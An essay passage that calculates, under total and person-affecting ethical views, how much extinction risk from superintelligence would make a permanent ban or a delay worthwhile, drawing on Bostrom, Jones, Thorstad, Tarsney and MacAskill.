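A tool needs someone to supervise it, but a probe in the Andromeda galaxy would wait about five million years for an answer from Earth. It would have to act alone, cope with asteroids and planets nobody had studied, and build an entire industry. That requires high autonomy and probably broad generality. If the job also requires the intelligence of a good engineer, the probe would have all three of the properties that Aguirre wants to keep apart. An acorn grows into a tree without intelligence, so a sufficiently detailed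 fixed programme might be enough, but nobody has shown that it would be.

If it isn't, we would lose as much under a permanent version of Aguirre's rule as under a ban on unattended replication. The break-even probability would be 87 percent if crews could travel between galaxies at half the speed of light, and almost 100 percent if they could never leave the Milky Way. So even if tools give nearly all the benefits this century, that claim could be wrong by a factor of billions for the far future.

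A ban on superintelligence alone would avoid this loss, because it would permit AI of roughly human ability to run the probes. Civilization could then reach nearly every galaxy that it could have reached otherwise. The retained share would be

r = a × b,

where a is the share of the galaxies that people still reach and b is the value they get from each galaxy, compared with what superintelligence would have helped them get. Even 10 million years of slower research would leave a at 0.998, so r is nearly equal to b. For r to be 0.001, superintelligence would have to make each galaxy a thousand times more valuable. It might do so by designing much happier minds or much more efficient computers, provided that people could never find those designs without it.

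Some longtermists, who think the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today, argue that not developing advanced AI should worry people as much as developing it badly. Without it, they say, civilization would stagnate, stay exposed to natural disasters and never settle other star systems, and a future that realized only a billionth of humanity's potential would be almost as great a loss as extinction. This supports a high break-even probability for a ban on all advanced AI. But by advanced AI they mean any system that can plan and understand its strategic situation. Such a system need not be smarter than a person, so a ban on superintelligence alone would still allow much of what they want. They also concede that a great future may be possible without AI, though much less likely. If going without AI cut the chance from 50 percent to 5 percent, r would be 0.1, far more than a billionth.

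### Cleverer people and slower work

People could also make themselves more intelligent through genetic changes, drugs or devices connected to the brain. A ban on superintelligence would not cover enhanced people, because they are not AIs. Soares writes that the outcome without superintelligence depends heavily on how much enhancement people allow, and that many kinds of mind worth exploring lie not far beyond the present human range.

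Human enhancement has plenty of time to work. Even a million-year delay, which would put very few galaxies out of reach, allows for over 30,000 generations. How far enhancement can go is uncertain. A living brain has to fit in a body, stay cool and survive childhood, and even the best possible one may be far less capable than a machine could be. Enhanced people would start out with human motives, which makes them easier to trust than a machine whose goals nobody understands, but a small group much cleverer than everyone else could still seize power.

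The other substitute is more people working for longer. Soares grants that ordinary minds could probably do a decent part of a superintelligence's work if an enormous number of them cooperated well and were willing to go very slowly. This might take relatively little time. Suppose, as a rough estimate, that a superintelligent research project did as much in ten years as a million people thinking at a thousand times normal speed. That is 10^10 years of human work. If one in every thousand people did research in a population of ten billion, they would finish the same work in 1,000 years.

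Many people working together can replace a superintelligence only on problems that they can divide up. A thousand average chess players who vote on each move don't play like a grandmaster, and some discoveries may require one mind to hold more ideas at once than any human can. But people get around the limits of memory by writing things down, and they now have machines that search, calculate and check proofs. With these tools, a civilization without superintelligence would probably find most of the important physics and engineering eventually. It is much less clear that it would find the best ways to live, because those may depend on experiences that no human mind can have.

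Someone who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that tools, enhancement and patience together would fully replace superintelligence should accept a risk of at most 70 percent. To justify a 97 percent risk, they would have to be almost sure that all three would fail even over millions of years.

### Enforcing a ban among the stars

Soares's more hopeful odds, the ones without aliens, depend on people always being free to leave a failing society and start another elsewhere. Without that freedom, he thinks there is a big chance humanity would get stuck in a bad state and never make much use of the stars. A permanent ban would threaten the freedom to leave, because any group that left could build superintelligence once it was out of sight.

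Settling the universe makes the problem much worse. If there were a one-in-a-billion chance in each of 4 billion galaxies that someone would ever break the ban, the chance of at least one violation would be about 98 percent. A central authority couldn't keep watch over them all, because cosmic expansion will eventually cut off each cluster of galaxies from the others. Every cluster would then have to enforce the ban alone, forever. A violation might go well, in which case the ban would only have delayed superintelligence in that part of the universe. It might also cause the catastrophe that the ban was supposed to prevent, in every galaxy the resulting AI could reach.

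A government determined to prevent this might forbid people from leaving the solar system. Humanity would then keep one star out of about 4 × 10^20. If the value of a future is proportional to its size, almost any risk from superintelligence would be worth taking to avoid that loss.

Enforcing a ban could add to the long-run loss. MIRI's agreement would restrict research into more efficient AI chips, because better chips make it easier to train a dangerous system in secret. If that rule froze chips at today's efficiency forever, a star could run at most 0.5 percent of the digital minds that Bostrom expected. The draft treaty could reach even further, because its definition of AI covers any computational system that performs tasks requiring planning or learning, which would include a copied human brain. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction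 of humanity, and a large group of such copies, running much faster than living people, might meet that definition.

| Permanent ban | What limits the future | Retained share | Break-even probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI far beyond human ability | Less value from each galaxy (half, for illustration) | 0.5 | 50% |
| All highly autonomous, general and intelligent AI | Crews in place of probes, at half the speed of light | 0.13 | 87% |
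| Advanced AI and radical enhancement, with no aliens | Soares's odds | at least 0.13 | at most 87% |
| The same, with aliens possible | Soares's odds | at least 0.03 | at most 97% |
| Superintelligence and better AI chips, if value is proportional to computing | Today's chips | 0.0006 to 0.005 | 99.5% to 99.94% |
| Superintelligence and all travel beyond the solar system | One star | about 2 × 10^-21 | almost 100% |

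The narrowest ban loses the least, and its break-even probability is within the range of risks that people seriously discuss. But it would be the hardest to maintain. Aguirre warns that AI systems as good as human AI researchers could quickly design much more powerful successors, so a civilization that kept human-level AI would have to stop it from doing this, everywhere and for as long as the ban lasted.

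## The same ban judged by the interests of people alive today

Nearly all of the value considered so far belongs to people who may never be born. On a person-affecting view, creating extra happy people is not in itself a gain, and an outcome is good or bad only through its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. On this view, a permanent ban on superintelligence deprives people now living of the longer and better lives they could have had. Delay is also much more serious, because people die while they wait.

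Bostrom had already noted this in his 2003 paper on astronomical waste. If nobody alive in 2003 would ever benefit from the resources of space, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of six billion people. That loss would be terrible but roughly comparable to those from poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be one important cause among several. He then argued that people should assign at least a 1 percent chance to breakthroughs that would keep some of them alive long enough to share in settling space. More money does little for someone who is already rich, but resources that provided longer life and greater mental powers might keep their value. Someone who accepts this has to weigh the risk of dying in a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before the technology arrives.

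### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom works out this balance in his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a heart condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. He writes that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since about 170,000 people die every day.

In his simplest model, people either launch superintelligence now or never do. Without it, they have 40 years left on average, which is world life expectancy (73) minus the median age (just over 30), rounded. With it, medicine holds everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent, for an average of 1,400 more years. If a launch has a probability p of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, or

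p < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

This is the break-even formula with a retained share of 40/1,400, or about 0.03. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the retained share would be 40/60 and the break-even probability 33 percent. Bostrom also allows for life being better after a successful launch.

| Average years left after success | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
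| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The 97 percent figure assumes that nothing else can stop ageing in time. If there were a one-in-ten chance that ordinary medical research would give the same 1,400 years to people now alive, the break-even probability would fall to 87 percent. With a one-in-two chance, it would fall to 49 percent. Bostrom agrees that an anti-ageing breakthrough from another source could justify a much longer wait, but he doesn't estimate how likely one is.

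The threshold also depends on the assumption that a failed launch kills everyone. Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be as high as 100 percent. For example, if a failure spared 3 percent of people and they lived for 1,400 years, the average would be 42 years per person, slightly more than people have left now. But a failure could also be worse than death. If it were as bad for people as a success would be good, the tolerable chance would be about 49 percent.

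### How long to wait

People can also wait for safety research to reduce the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). If p(t) is the risk of launching after t years, a person can expect to live for another

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p(t))/m₁

years. The part before the plus sign counts the years people live while waiting. The rest is the chance of still being alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by 1,400 years.

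The table gives the wait that makes E(t) largest, for several starting risks.

| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
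| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 years |

(Where the table has 31 years, Bostrom prints 14.3, but his formula gives 31.)

If the risk falls at a continuous rate k, people should launch once it is down to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k). This threshold is 19 percent if the risk falls by 10 percent a year. It rises to 69 percent if the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, because waiting for a lower risk would then lose more years of life than it saved.

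If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, launching at once gives people an average of 700 more years of life, and launching after 9.4 years gives about 910. A 50-year wait still gives about 430, while a permanent ban gives 40.

The model probably overstates the harm of short delays. It uses a death rate of 2.5 percent a year, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, less than 0.8 percent of the world's population. Forty years may be the right average remaining lifespan, but most of the deaths will come later than they do in the model. With a death rate of 1 percent a year, which is closer to what people alive today will face over the next two decades, the best wait in this example is about 17 years.

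The best wait also depends heavily on age. In the same example, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about four months for someone with ten years left to live and about 14 years for someone with 70 years left. Bostrom adds that giving extra weight to the worst off would generally favour an earlier launch, since people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and often less time left.

#### Discounting, better lives and diminishing returns

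Bostrom then discounts future years of life. If people value each year 3 percent less than the one before, an average of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years at full value, and an average of 40 is worth 18. The retained share rises from 0.03 to 0.56, so the break-even probability drops from 97 to 44 percent. Discounting changes the waits in most of his examples far less.

If life after a successful launch is twice as good, the break-even probability rises again, to 72 percent. Improving life further has a limited effect on timing. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, people should still wait when it is above 34 percent, however good life would be afterwards, because a short wait makes them more likely to reach that life.

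Extra years may also matter less to someone who already expects many. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. Using estimates from health economics, Bostrom makes the value of a life proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74. Applying this directly to 40 and 1,400 years lowers the break-even probability only from 97 to 93 percent. Someone with these preferences would still accept a coin flip between dying today and living another 102 years, rather than a certain 40, which many people would surely refuse.

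| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 80% risk, falling 10% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All years count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 14 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 76 years |
| The same, and later life twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 27 years |
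| The same, and diminishing returns | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 32 years |

A more extreme view is that about seventy years make a full life and further years add little. Bostrom accepts that this would lengthen the best wait considerably, but thinks people find the view plausible mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

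Some of the waits in his tables are so long that they amount to relinquishment. With a 3 percent discount rate and a 50 percent risk that falls by only 0.1 percent a year, the optimal wait is 142 years, by which time nearly everyone now alive would be dead. If the risk didn't fall at all, people should never launch. So a person-affecting view can support a permanent ban if people discount their own future and safety research achieves very little.

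### Moving fast, then pausing

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system they could launch, because they can then study the system itself and use it to help with the research. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent a year for the next 12 months, and more slowly after that. Over those first 16 months, the risk falls by almost half.

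Suppose the technology is five years away, and the risk of launching it starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year until the technology arrives. The best plan is then to pause for 1.3 years before launching. If developers could have the technology immediately, taking it and pausing for about four years before launch would be better still, an approach Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". People would get the benefits two years sooner, but the launch risk would be about 20 percent instead of 15.

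The advice depends on his schedule for safety progress, which is a guess. Many of the best pauses last exactly 3.6 months or 1.3 years because that is when he assumes progress slows down. In the model, reaching the technology faster also adds no danger of its own, but a real race might leave developers with worse security, less understanding of their systems and no time to pause.

Bostrom also warns that a pause could turn into a permanent ban. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may want to wait a few more decades, and by then others with the same reasons will have replaced them. He thinks this danger is greatest under a strictly enforced international prohibition, which leaves nowhere for development to continue. It is smaller when a leading company pauses alone, since its pause ends when a competitor catches up.

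### Jones on wealth and longer life

Economic growth alone justifies much less risk than longer life does. Jones's finding that people would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 50-fold rise in consumption holds only if welfare keeps rising without limit. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) assumes that AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone each year. People should then keep using it until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the growth rate is ten times the annual risk. In the United States a year of life is now worth about $250,000, roughly six times a year's consumption of $40,000.

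If each doubling of consumption adds the same welfare (γ = 1), the value of life rises so slowly that consumption must grow 55-fold before people should stop using the AI. This takes 40 years, which is why the total risk is one in three. If γ is 2, welfare has a ceiling, and consumption needs to grow by only 57 percent. People should then stop after 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the ratio of growth to risk is only five, so people shouldn't use the AI at all for either value of γ.

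A second version of the model has a single decision with a one-time risk, so the break-even formula applies directly. Jones uses it for AI that only makes people richer and for AI that also cuts the annual death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
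| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When welfare has a ceiling, even infinite wealth justifies a risk of only a few percent. That ceiling doesn't limit the gains from living longer. At Jones's effective discount rate of 1 percent, doubling life expectancy would by itself justify a 25 percent risk, which is almost all of the 27 percent in the bottom row.

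Jones counts the welfare of people not yet born, so his model isn't strictly person-affecting. But births affect the results in the table only by lowering the effective discount rate, so it applies equally to people alive today who discount their own future by 1 percent a year. In his most striking result, where the effective discount rate is slightly below zero, longer lives justify a risk of over 90 percent even when γ is 3, but largely because so many later generations would enjoy them.

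### Objections to Bostrom's paper

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that readers will take Bostrom's paper as a case for rushing ahead, and that Bostrom can deflect complaints by saying he was only working out what one ethical view implies. Häggström asks why he published this analysis first and left the one that counts future generations for later. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom conceded that people might well quote it in this misleading way. He said he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it deserves a place in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which each plausible ethical view has some seats.

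That is a fair defence of doing the calculation. The paper states near the start and again in its conclusion that it considers only existing people, but readers who remember only the surgery comparison may miss this.

Another reader pointed out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality. Suppose medieval alchemists had an elixir with a 5 percent chance of giving everyone 1,400 more years of life and a 95 percent chance of killing everyone. People who took it could expect 70 more years on average, so those with 40 years left should have taken it. Nearly every such gamble would have ended in extinction, and nobody born since would have lived. On a strict person-affecting view, the loss of those later lives is no reason to refuse the elixir.

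The 97 percent figure looks even stranger if p is the share of people who die, as Bostrom allows in a footnote. The calculation then favours killing 97 percent of humanity so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would reject that, yet it is better for humanity's future than the original gamble, because the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom replies that the figure is only the point where a launch stops raising life expectancy, not a risk he calls acceptable. He adds that killing people on purpose may be worse than allowing a technology to go ahead, even if the numbers are the same. Jones raises the same issue about his own model, which treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, so they would accept less risk.

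#### What living people want

Existing people care about more than how long they live. Jan Kulveit, another participant in the LessWrong discussion, mentioned that people also want their children to be happy, the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours waiting but concern for ageing parents favours hurrying, so the two may roughly cancel. He agreed that his analysis left out the wish for humanity to continue, and said it belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk.

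Participants disagreed about how strongly people want humanity to continue. One cited falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked in the simplest way didn't find human extinction uniquely bad. Bostrom noted that governments spend much more on present citizens than on nuclear waste or climate change. But people can care less about future people and still want there to be some, and the paper's calculations give humanity's continuation no weight.

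Even a moderate wish for humanity to continue could change the best launch date considerably, though it hardly affects the choice between launching now and never launching. If each person valued humanity's survival as much as 40 more years of their own life, and humanity would survive under a ban, the break-even probability would fall only from 97 to 94 percent. In the earlier example with a 50 percent starting risk, however, waiting 20 years instead of 9.4 would cut the risk at launch from 19 to 6 percent. The longer wait would reduce the average person's expected years of life by about a tenth, which many parents might gladly accept.

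Häggström also thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. When Kulveit made a similar point, Bostrom replied that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still use an analysis of the risks. This reply is reasonable as far as it goes, but a patient who chooses surgery risks only their own life, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would risk the lives of billions of people who might have said no.

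### Why the two views disagree about delay

People who count all future lives equally (the total view) and people who count only existing lives can both oppose a permanent ban, since each group may lose most of what it values. They differ far more about waiting. At the rate Ord gives, a year's delay loses one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies. In Bostrom's model, a year's delay before a safe launch loses about 2.4 percent of the years that living people could expect, a share over 100 million times as large.

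The table uses the same example of a 50 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year. For the total view, it assumes a 0.1 percent yearly chance that something else destroys civilization first.

| | Total view | Person-affecting view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best wait | 38 years | 9.4 years |
| Risk at launch | 1% | 19% |
| Loss from a safe 1,000-year ban | One part in 5 million | The same as from a permanent ban |

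The person-affecting view can even weigh more heavily against a permanent ban than the total view does. If cleverer people, weaker AI and patient research eventually preserved half of the future's value, the break-even probability on the total view would be 50 percent. People alive today wouldn't live long enough to benefit from these substitutes, so the break-even probability for them would stay at 97 percent.

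In this example, both views favour waiting at least nine years. Someone who counts future generations would then wait about 28 more years to bring the risk down from 19 percent to 1 percent. At the death rate in Bostrom's model, about half of the people still alive after the first nine years would die during those 28 years.

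## How the answer depends on what counts as valuable

A person-affecting view changes the answer by leaving out people who may never exist. Even if they are included, putting the break-even probability for a ban close to 100 percent still depends on assuming that value adds up without limit, that a surviving civilization can reach the stars and last there, and that life there would be good.

Suppose a permanent ban secures a good future on Earth with value v, while a civilization that develops the technology might achieve a cosmic future with value V. Let c now be the chance that such a future is attainable at all. If it isn't, a civilization that survives the technology still has v. Developing has an expected value of (1 − p)(cV + (1 − c)v), and the two options are equal at

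p* = 1 − 1/(c × V/v + 1 − c).

| V/v | c = 1 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.001 | c = 10^-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 9% | 0.1% | almost 0 |
| 10 | 90% | 47% | 0.9% | almost 0 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 50% | almost 0 |
| 10^20 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

If value is proportional to the number of stars a civilization settles, V/v is over 10^20. In that case, p* is 99.99999999 percent even if the chance of a cosmic future is only one in ten billion.

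### Tiny chances of enormous gains

Critics call this way of choosing fanatical because it ranks a tiny chance of an enormous gain above any certain good. Refusing such gambles creates problems too, as Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*.

In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 percent. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every swap seems worth taking, but after 50,000 of them the person dies that night, holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years that had less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

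Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of ranking such gambles has at least one of three awkward features. It may be reckless, ranking a tiny chance of a large enough gain above any sure thing. It may be timid, so that past some point no increase in the gain, however large, makes up for a very slight fall in the chance of getting it. Or it may rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

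The universe's finite size makes the choice less stark than the devil's tickets suggest. Getting from v to 10^20 times v takes only 20 tenfold steps. Someone who would let their chance of success fall by at most 0.1 percent for each tenfold gain would accept a total risk of about 2 percent. At 1 percent for each doubling, they would accept 49 percent, and at 10 percent for each doubling, they would accept 99.9 percent. All of these people think that more is always better, but they can avoid the fanatical answer if they care much less about each extra galaxy than about the one before.

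A stricter view is that value has a ceiling. If the best cosmic future is only ten times as good as a good future on Earth, and there is a 10 percent chance of attaining it, p* is 47 percent. Such a ceiling might be right if most of what matters is knowledge, art or a variety of ways to live, because a billion more galaxies would add little to these.

Beckstead and Thomas object that a ceiling makes the value of present actions depend on remote events. If great civilizations flourished long ago in distant galaxies, the universe may already be close to its maximum value, so greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people would hardly matter. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, an essay series partly written with Fin Moorhouse, points out a different problem. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, humanity's share of the total is so small that value is nearly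 proportional to resources over the range humans can affect, and p* stays high. A ceiling on only the value humanity adds would avoid both problems. But then a happy life would count for less if humans had already lived many like it, but not if aliens had.

It is also harder to defend a limit on how much bad things can count in total. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that an extra year of misery becomes less bad because there have been many others. If the total value of happiness is limited but the total badness of suffering is not, the chance of a cosmic future full of suffering can outweigh everything good about settling space.

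Another way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore very unlikely outcomes. If people ignored every chance below one in a million, they would ignore a c of 10^-10, and no risk of catastrophe would be worth taking. But if c is 0.1, the chance of a cosmic future stays above one in a million until p reaches 99.999 percent, so the rule removes only the most extreme results. The rule's results also depend on how finely people divide up the possibilities. A 50 percent chance of ten happy years can be divided into many slightly different decades, each unlikely enough to ignore. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem by ignoring only the best and worst ends of the range of outcomes, but they think the result is an especially implausible kind of timidity.

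### Risk that never goes away

Settling the universe takes a long time, and a civilization in constant danger may not last that long. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad starts from a model in which every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction, R. The expected future is then worth (1 − R)/R centuries, which is four centuries if R is 20 percent and 999 if R is 0.1 percent.

Growth raises these totals. Thorstad's appendix includes a model in which expansion through space makes the nth century n^3 times as valuable as a century now. With a 20 percent risk per century, the expected value of the future is then 2,420 times that of a century now, and 605 times what it would be without growth. If V/v is 605 and settlement is certain to be possible, p* is 99.8 percent when expansion begins at once, but each century of delay reduces the expected gain by a fifth.

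| Risk per century | Expansion starts now | In 3,000 years | In 10,000 years | In 100,000 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 99.8% | 43% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 5% | almost 100% | 99.99% | 99.6% | almost 0 |
| 1% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 99.6% |

Anyone who expects a risk of 20 percent a century to continue for thousands of years has little reason to accept dangerous technologies in the hope of settling space. The usual reply is that the danger is temporary. Carl Sagan thought that civilizations pass through a "time of perils" after their technology outgrows their wisdom, and that those that survive it are then fairly safe.

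Thorstad calculates how short that period would have to be. Suppose the risk is 20 percent a century during the period and 0.1 percent a century afterward, and that people can reduce this century's risk by a tenth. If the period lasts two centuries, that reduction is worth 16 centuries of human life. (The paper gives 160 in one sentence, but that is the figure for a later risk of 0.01 percent.) If the period lasts fifty centuries, the reduction is worth a tenth of a century, because civilization will probably die out before the period ends.

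Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so soon or so far. Greater international unity would help, since each country now suffers only part of the loss from a catastrophe. But India and China each contain over 15 percent of the world's people, so a united world would have less than seven times the stake in preventing extinction that either has now. Colonies on nearby planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but much less from engineered diseases or hostile AI. Thorstad doesn't examine whether AI could end the danger, for instance by helping a single authority manage every other risk. A permanent ban on superintelligence might rule this out.

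The best reply to Thorstad doesn't require confidence that the risk will fall. Someone who sees only a 1 percent chance that it will, and no hope for a cosmic future otherwise, can set c at 0.01. Then p* is again almost 100 percent if V/v is 10^20, but 8 percent if V/v is 10. Thorstad's argument therefore supports a ban much more strongly for people who also limit the value they give to a very large future.

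#### How long a difference lasts

Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* examines a related doubt about whether anyone can predictably improve the far future. Any difference people make lasts only until a later event cancels it. A second catastrophe might destroy the civilization they saved. Or, if they failed to save it, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth or arrive from elsewhere and take its place. If such events happen at a constant yearly rate h, the chance that the difference still exists after t years is e^(−ht).

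Tarsney compares two ways of spending a million dollars. Public health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on preventing extinction would raise the chance of surviving the next thousand years by two in 100 trillion, on his very cautious estimate. If people spread at a tenth of the speed of light and each star supports 300 million of them, preventing extinction does more good when h is below about one in 7,400 a year. If people never leave the solar system, h has to be below about one in 80 million a year.

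The result is very sensitive to h because the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time. Over much of the range, dividing h by ten multiplies the expected benefit by 10,000. Even so, most of the benefit may come fairly early. If h is one in 100,000 a year, nearly all of it comes within about a million years.

For a decision about a ban, the possible arrival of another civilization hardly changes p*. Suppose that if humans don't settle the galaxies, there is a 99 percent chance that aliens will settle them and live equally well there. They could do so after either a ban or a catastrophe, so the expected loss is smaller in both cases. With V/v at 10^20, p* would still be almost 100 percent.

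Tarsney finds that uncertainty strengthens the case for prioritising the far future. If there is at least a one-in-1,000 chance that people will settle space, and a one-in-1,000 chance that h will then be one in a million or less, preventing extinction does at least 47 times as much good as the health programmes. But the case may then rest on combinations of events with a joint probability of 10^-18 or less, which brings back the worry about fanaticism. That worry is weaker for a decision about a whole technology, because building or banning superintelligence could change the probability of catastrophe by many percentage points, whereas spending a million dollars has almost no chance of changing humanity's fate. The only number that might still be tiny is c, and few people who have studied space travel would put it at one in ten billion.

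### Futures that fall far short

Even a civilization that lasts and spreads could waste most of its opportunity. MacAskill thinks humanity has a better than 80 percent chance of surviving this century, but expects a surviving civilization to achieve less than a tenth of what it could. If we take these figures as exactly 80 percent and one tenth, removing all the risk to survival would gain 2 percent of the value of the best future, while ensuring that survivors achieved the best future would gain 72 percent.

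MacAskill and Moorhouse explain the low estimate by treating value as a product of many factors, so that one serious mistake can ruin an otherwise excellent future. For example, people might own digital minds, misunderstand what makes a life go well, or let whoever reaches other star systems first keep them forever. If there are five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future scores 0.03, and only one in 1,000 scores above 0.48.

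This doesn't by itself favour a ban, because people who stay on Earth can make the same mistakes. If both futures achieve a tenth of their potential, V/v and p* don't change. The argument supports a ban only if the larger future is more likely to go wrong, which is possible, since the first settlers might lock in their values across billions of galaxies. Suppose V/v is 10 when both futures go well, but the cosmic civilization achieves only a tenth of its potential while people on Earth achieve all of theirs. V/v falls to 1, so the technology gains nothing and p* is zero. If V/v is 10^20, the same shortfall makes no practical difference.

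MacAskill and Moorhouse measure value by asking which gambles are worth hoping for, so their scale directly gives a break-even probability. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people with no war and very little suffering, and argue that it may fall far short of the best future. If so, people should prefer a 60 percent chance of a near-perfect future and a 40 percent chance of extinction to a guarantee of this utopia. They admit that this isn't intuitively obvious. Anyone who rejects it must think the utopia is worth at least 60 percent of the near-perfect future. If a ban could secure something like that utopia, p* for that person would be at most about 40 percent.

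In *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse also points out that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one need not be barren or neutral, and might be a wonderful place to live. This is a fair warning about the word "waste", though a total utilitarian can accept it and still take the gamble.

There are also reasons to hope for more than a tenth. *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) suggests that a minority who want to do good could bargain with everyone else. Someone who cares only about life on Earth, for example, might give up distant galaxies in exchange for very little. But bargaining could also reward threats. A group that threatened to create something terrible unless others met its demands could cancel the gains from trade, or leave everyone worse off.

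These arguments strengthen the case for delay. Vinding argues in *What might we infer about optimized futures?* that technology will probably approach its physical limits sooner or later, because better tools help with almost any goal. Values and institutions are less predictable, so improving them may do more lasting good than speeding up invention. On MacAskill's figures, raising the average value of a surviving future from 10 to 12.5 percent of the best possible would be worth as much as eliminating a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. Spending a few centuries on improving values and institutions would put very few galaxies out of reach.

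### Expansion as a source of harm

*High risk, low reward* cites the political scientist Daniel Deudney and the philosopher Émile Torres for the view that settling space could increase existential risk, for instance by leading to military conflict. In *Dark Skies* (2020), Deudney warns that people who can steer asteroids away from Earth can also steer them towards it. Torres argued in 2018 that settlers would come to differ in biology and beliefs, and that no government could keep the peace between worlds when messages take years to arrive, so each world might strike first out of fear. Vinding adds that an older civilization might see a younger one as a threat once the younger one's technology approached the same limits, and might permanently halt its development.

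Ćirković, who has long defended settlement as the only way to survive, answers part of this well. Nothing travels faster than light, so a civilization spread over many light years might have years to prepare for a disaster that began elsewhere. Wars would also have to destroy nearly all of a large cosmic future's value to make it worth less than life on one planet. If they destroyed 99.99 percent of its value, V/v would fall from 10^20 to 10^16.

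Deudney's warning is more persuasive about the near future, because rival powers with asteroid weapons could destroy civilization long before anyone reached another galaxy. This possibility makes developing the technology riskier, but it doesn't change how much risk would be worth taking.

The objection from suffering can change p* completely. Suppose a share s of mature futures are as bad as the rest are good. The average mature future is then worth (1 − 2s)V, and if a civilization that survives the technology is certain to reach maturity,

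p* = 1 − v/((1 − 2s)V), as long as s is below one half.

| Share of mature futures that are bad | p*, if V/v is 10 | p*, if V/v is 10^20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90% | almost 100% |
| 25% | 80% | almost 100% |
| 40% | 50% | almost 100% |
| 45% | 0 | almost 100% |
| 49% | Better not to develop at any risk | almost 100% |
| 50% | Better not to develop at any risk | Better not to develop at any risk |

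If half of mature futures are bad, the good and bad ones cancel out, and developing the technology has an expected value of zero. The ban is then better even if the technology carries no risk of catastrophe, because it secures a good future on Earth.

When V/v is 10^20, a rise in s from 49 to 50 percent changes the advice from taking almost any risk to taking none. Nobody can estimate s that precisely. People who count value without limit therefore can't rely on the size of the future to settle the question unless they are confident that good futures clearly outweigh bad ones.

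If suffering counts for more than happiness, fewer bad futures are enough to cancel out the value of the good ones. MacAskill tentatively estimates that suffering deserves 4 to 10 times the weight of happiness. If a bad future contains as much suffering as a good one contains happiness, the average mature future is worth nothing once 20 percent of them are bad at a weight of 4, or about 9 percent at a weight of 10.

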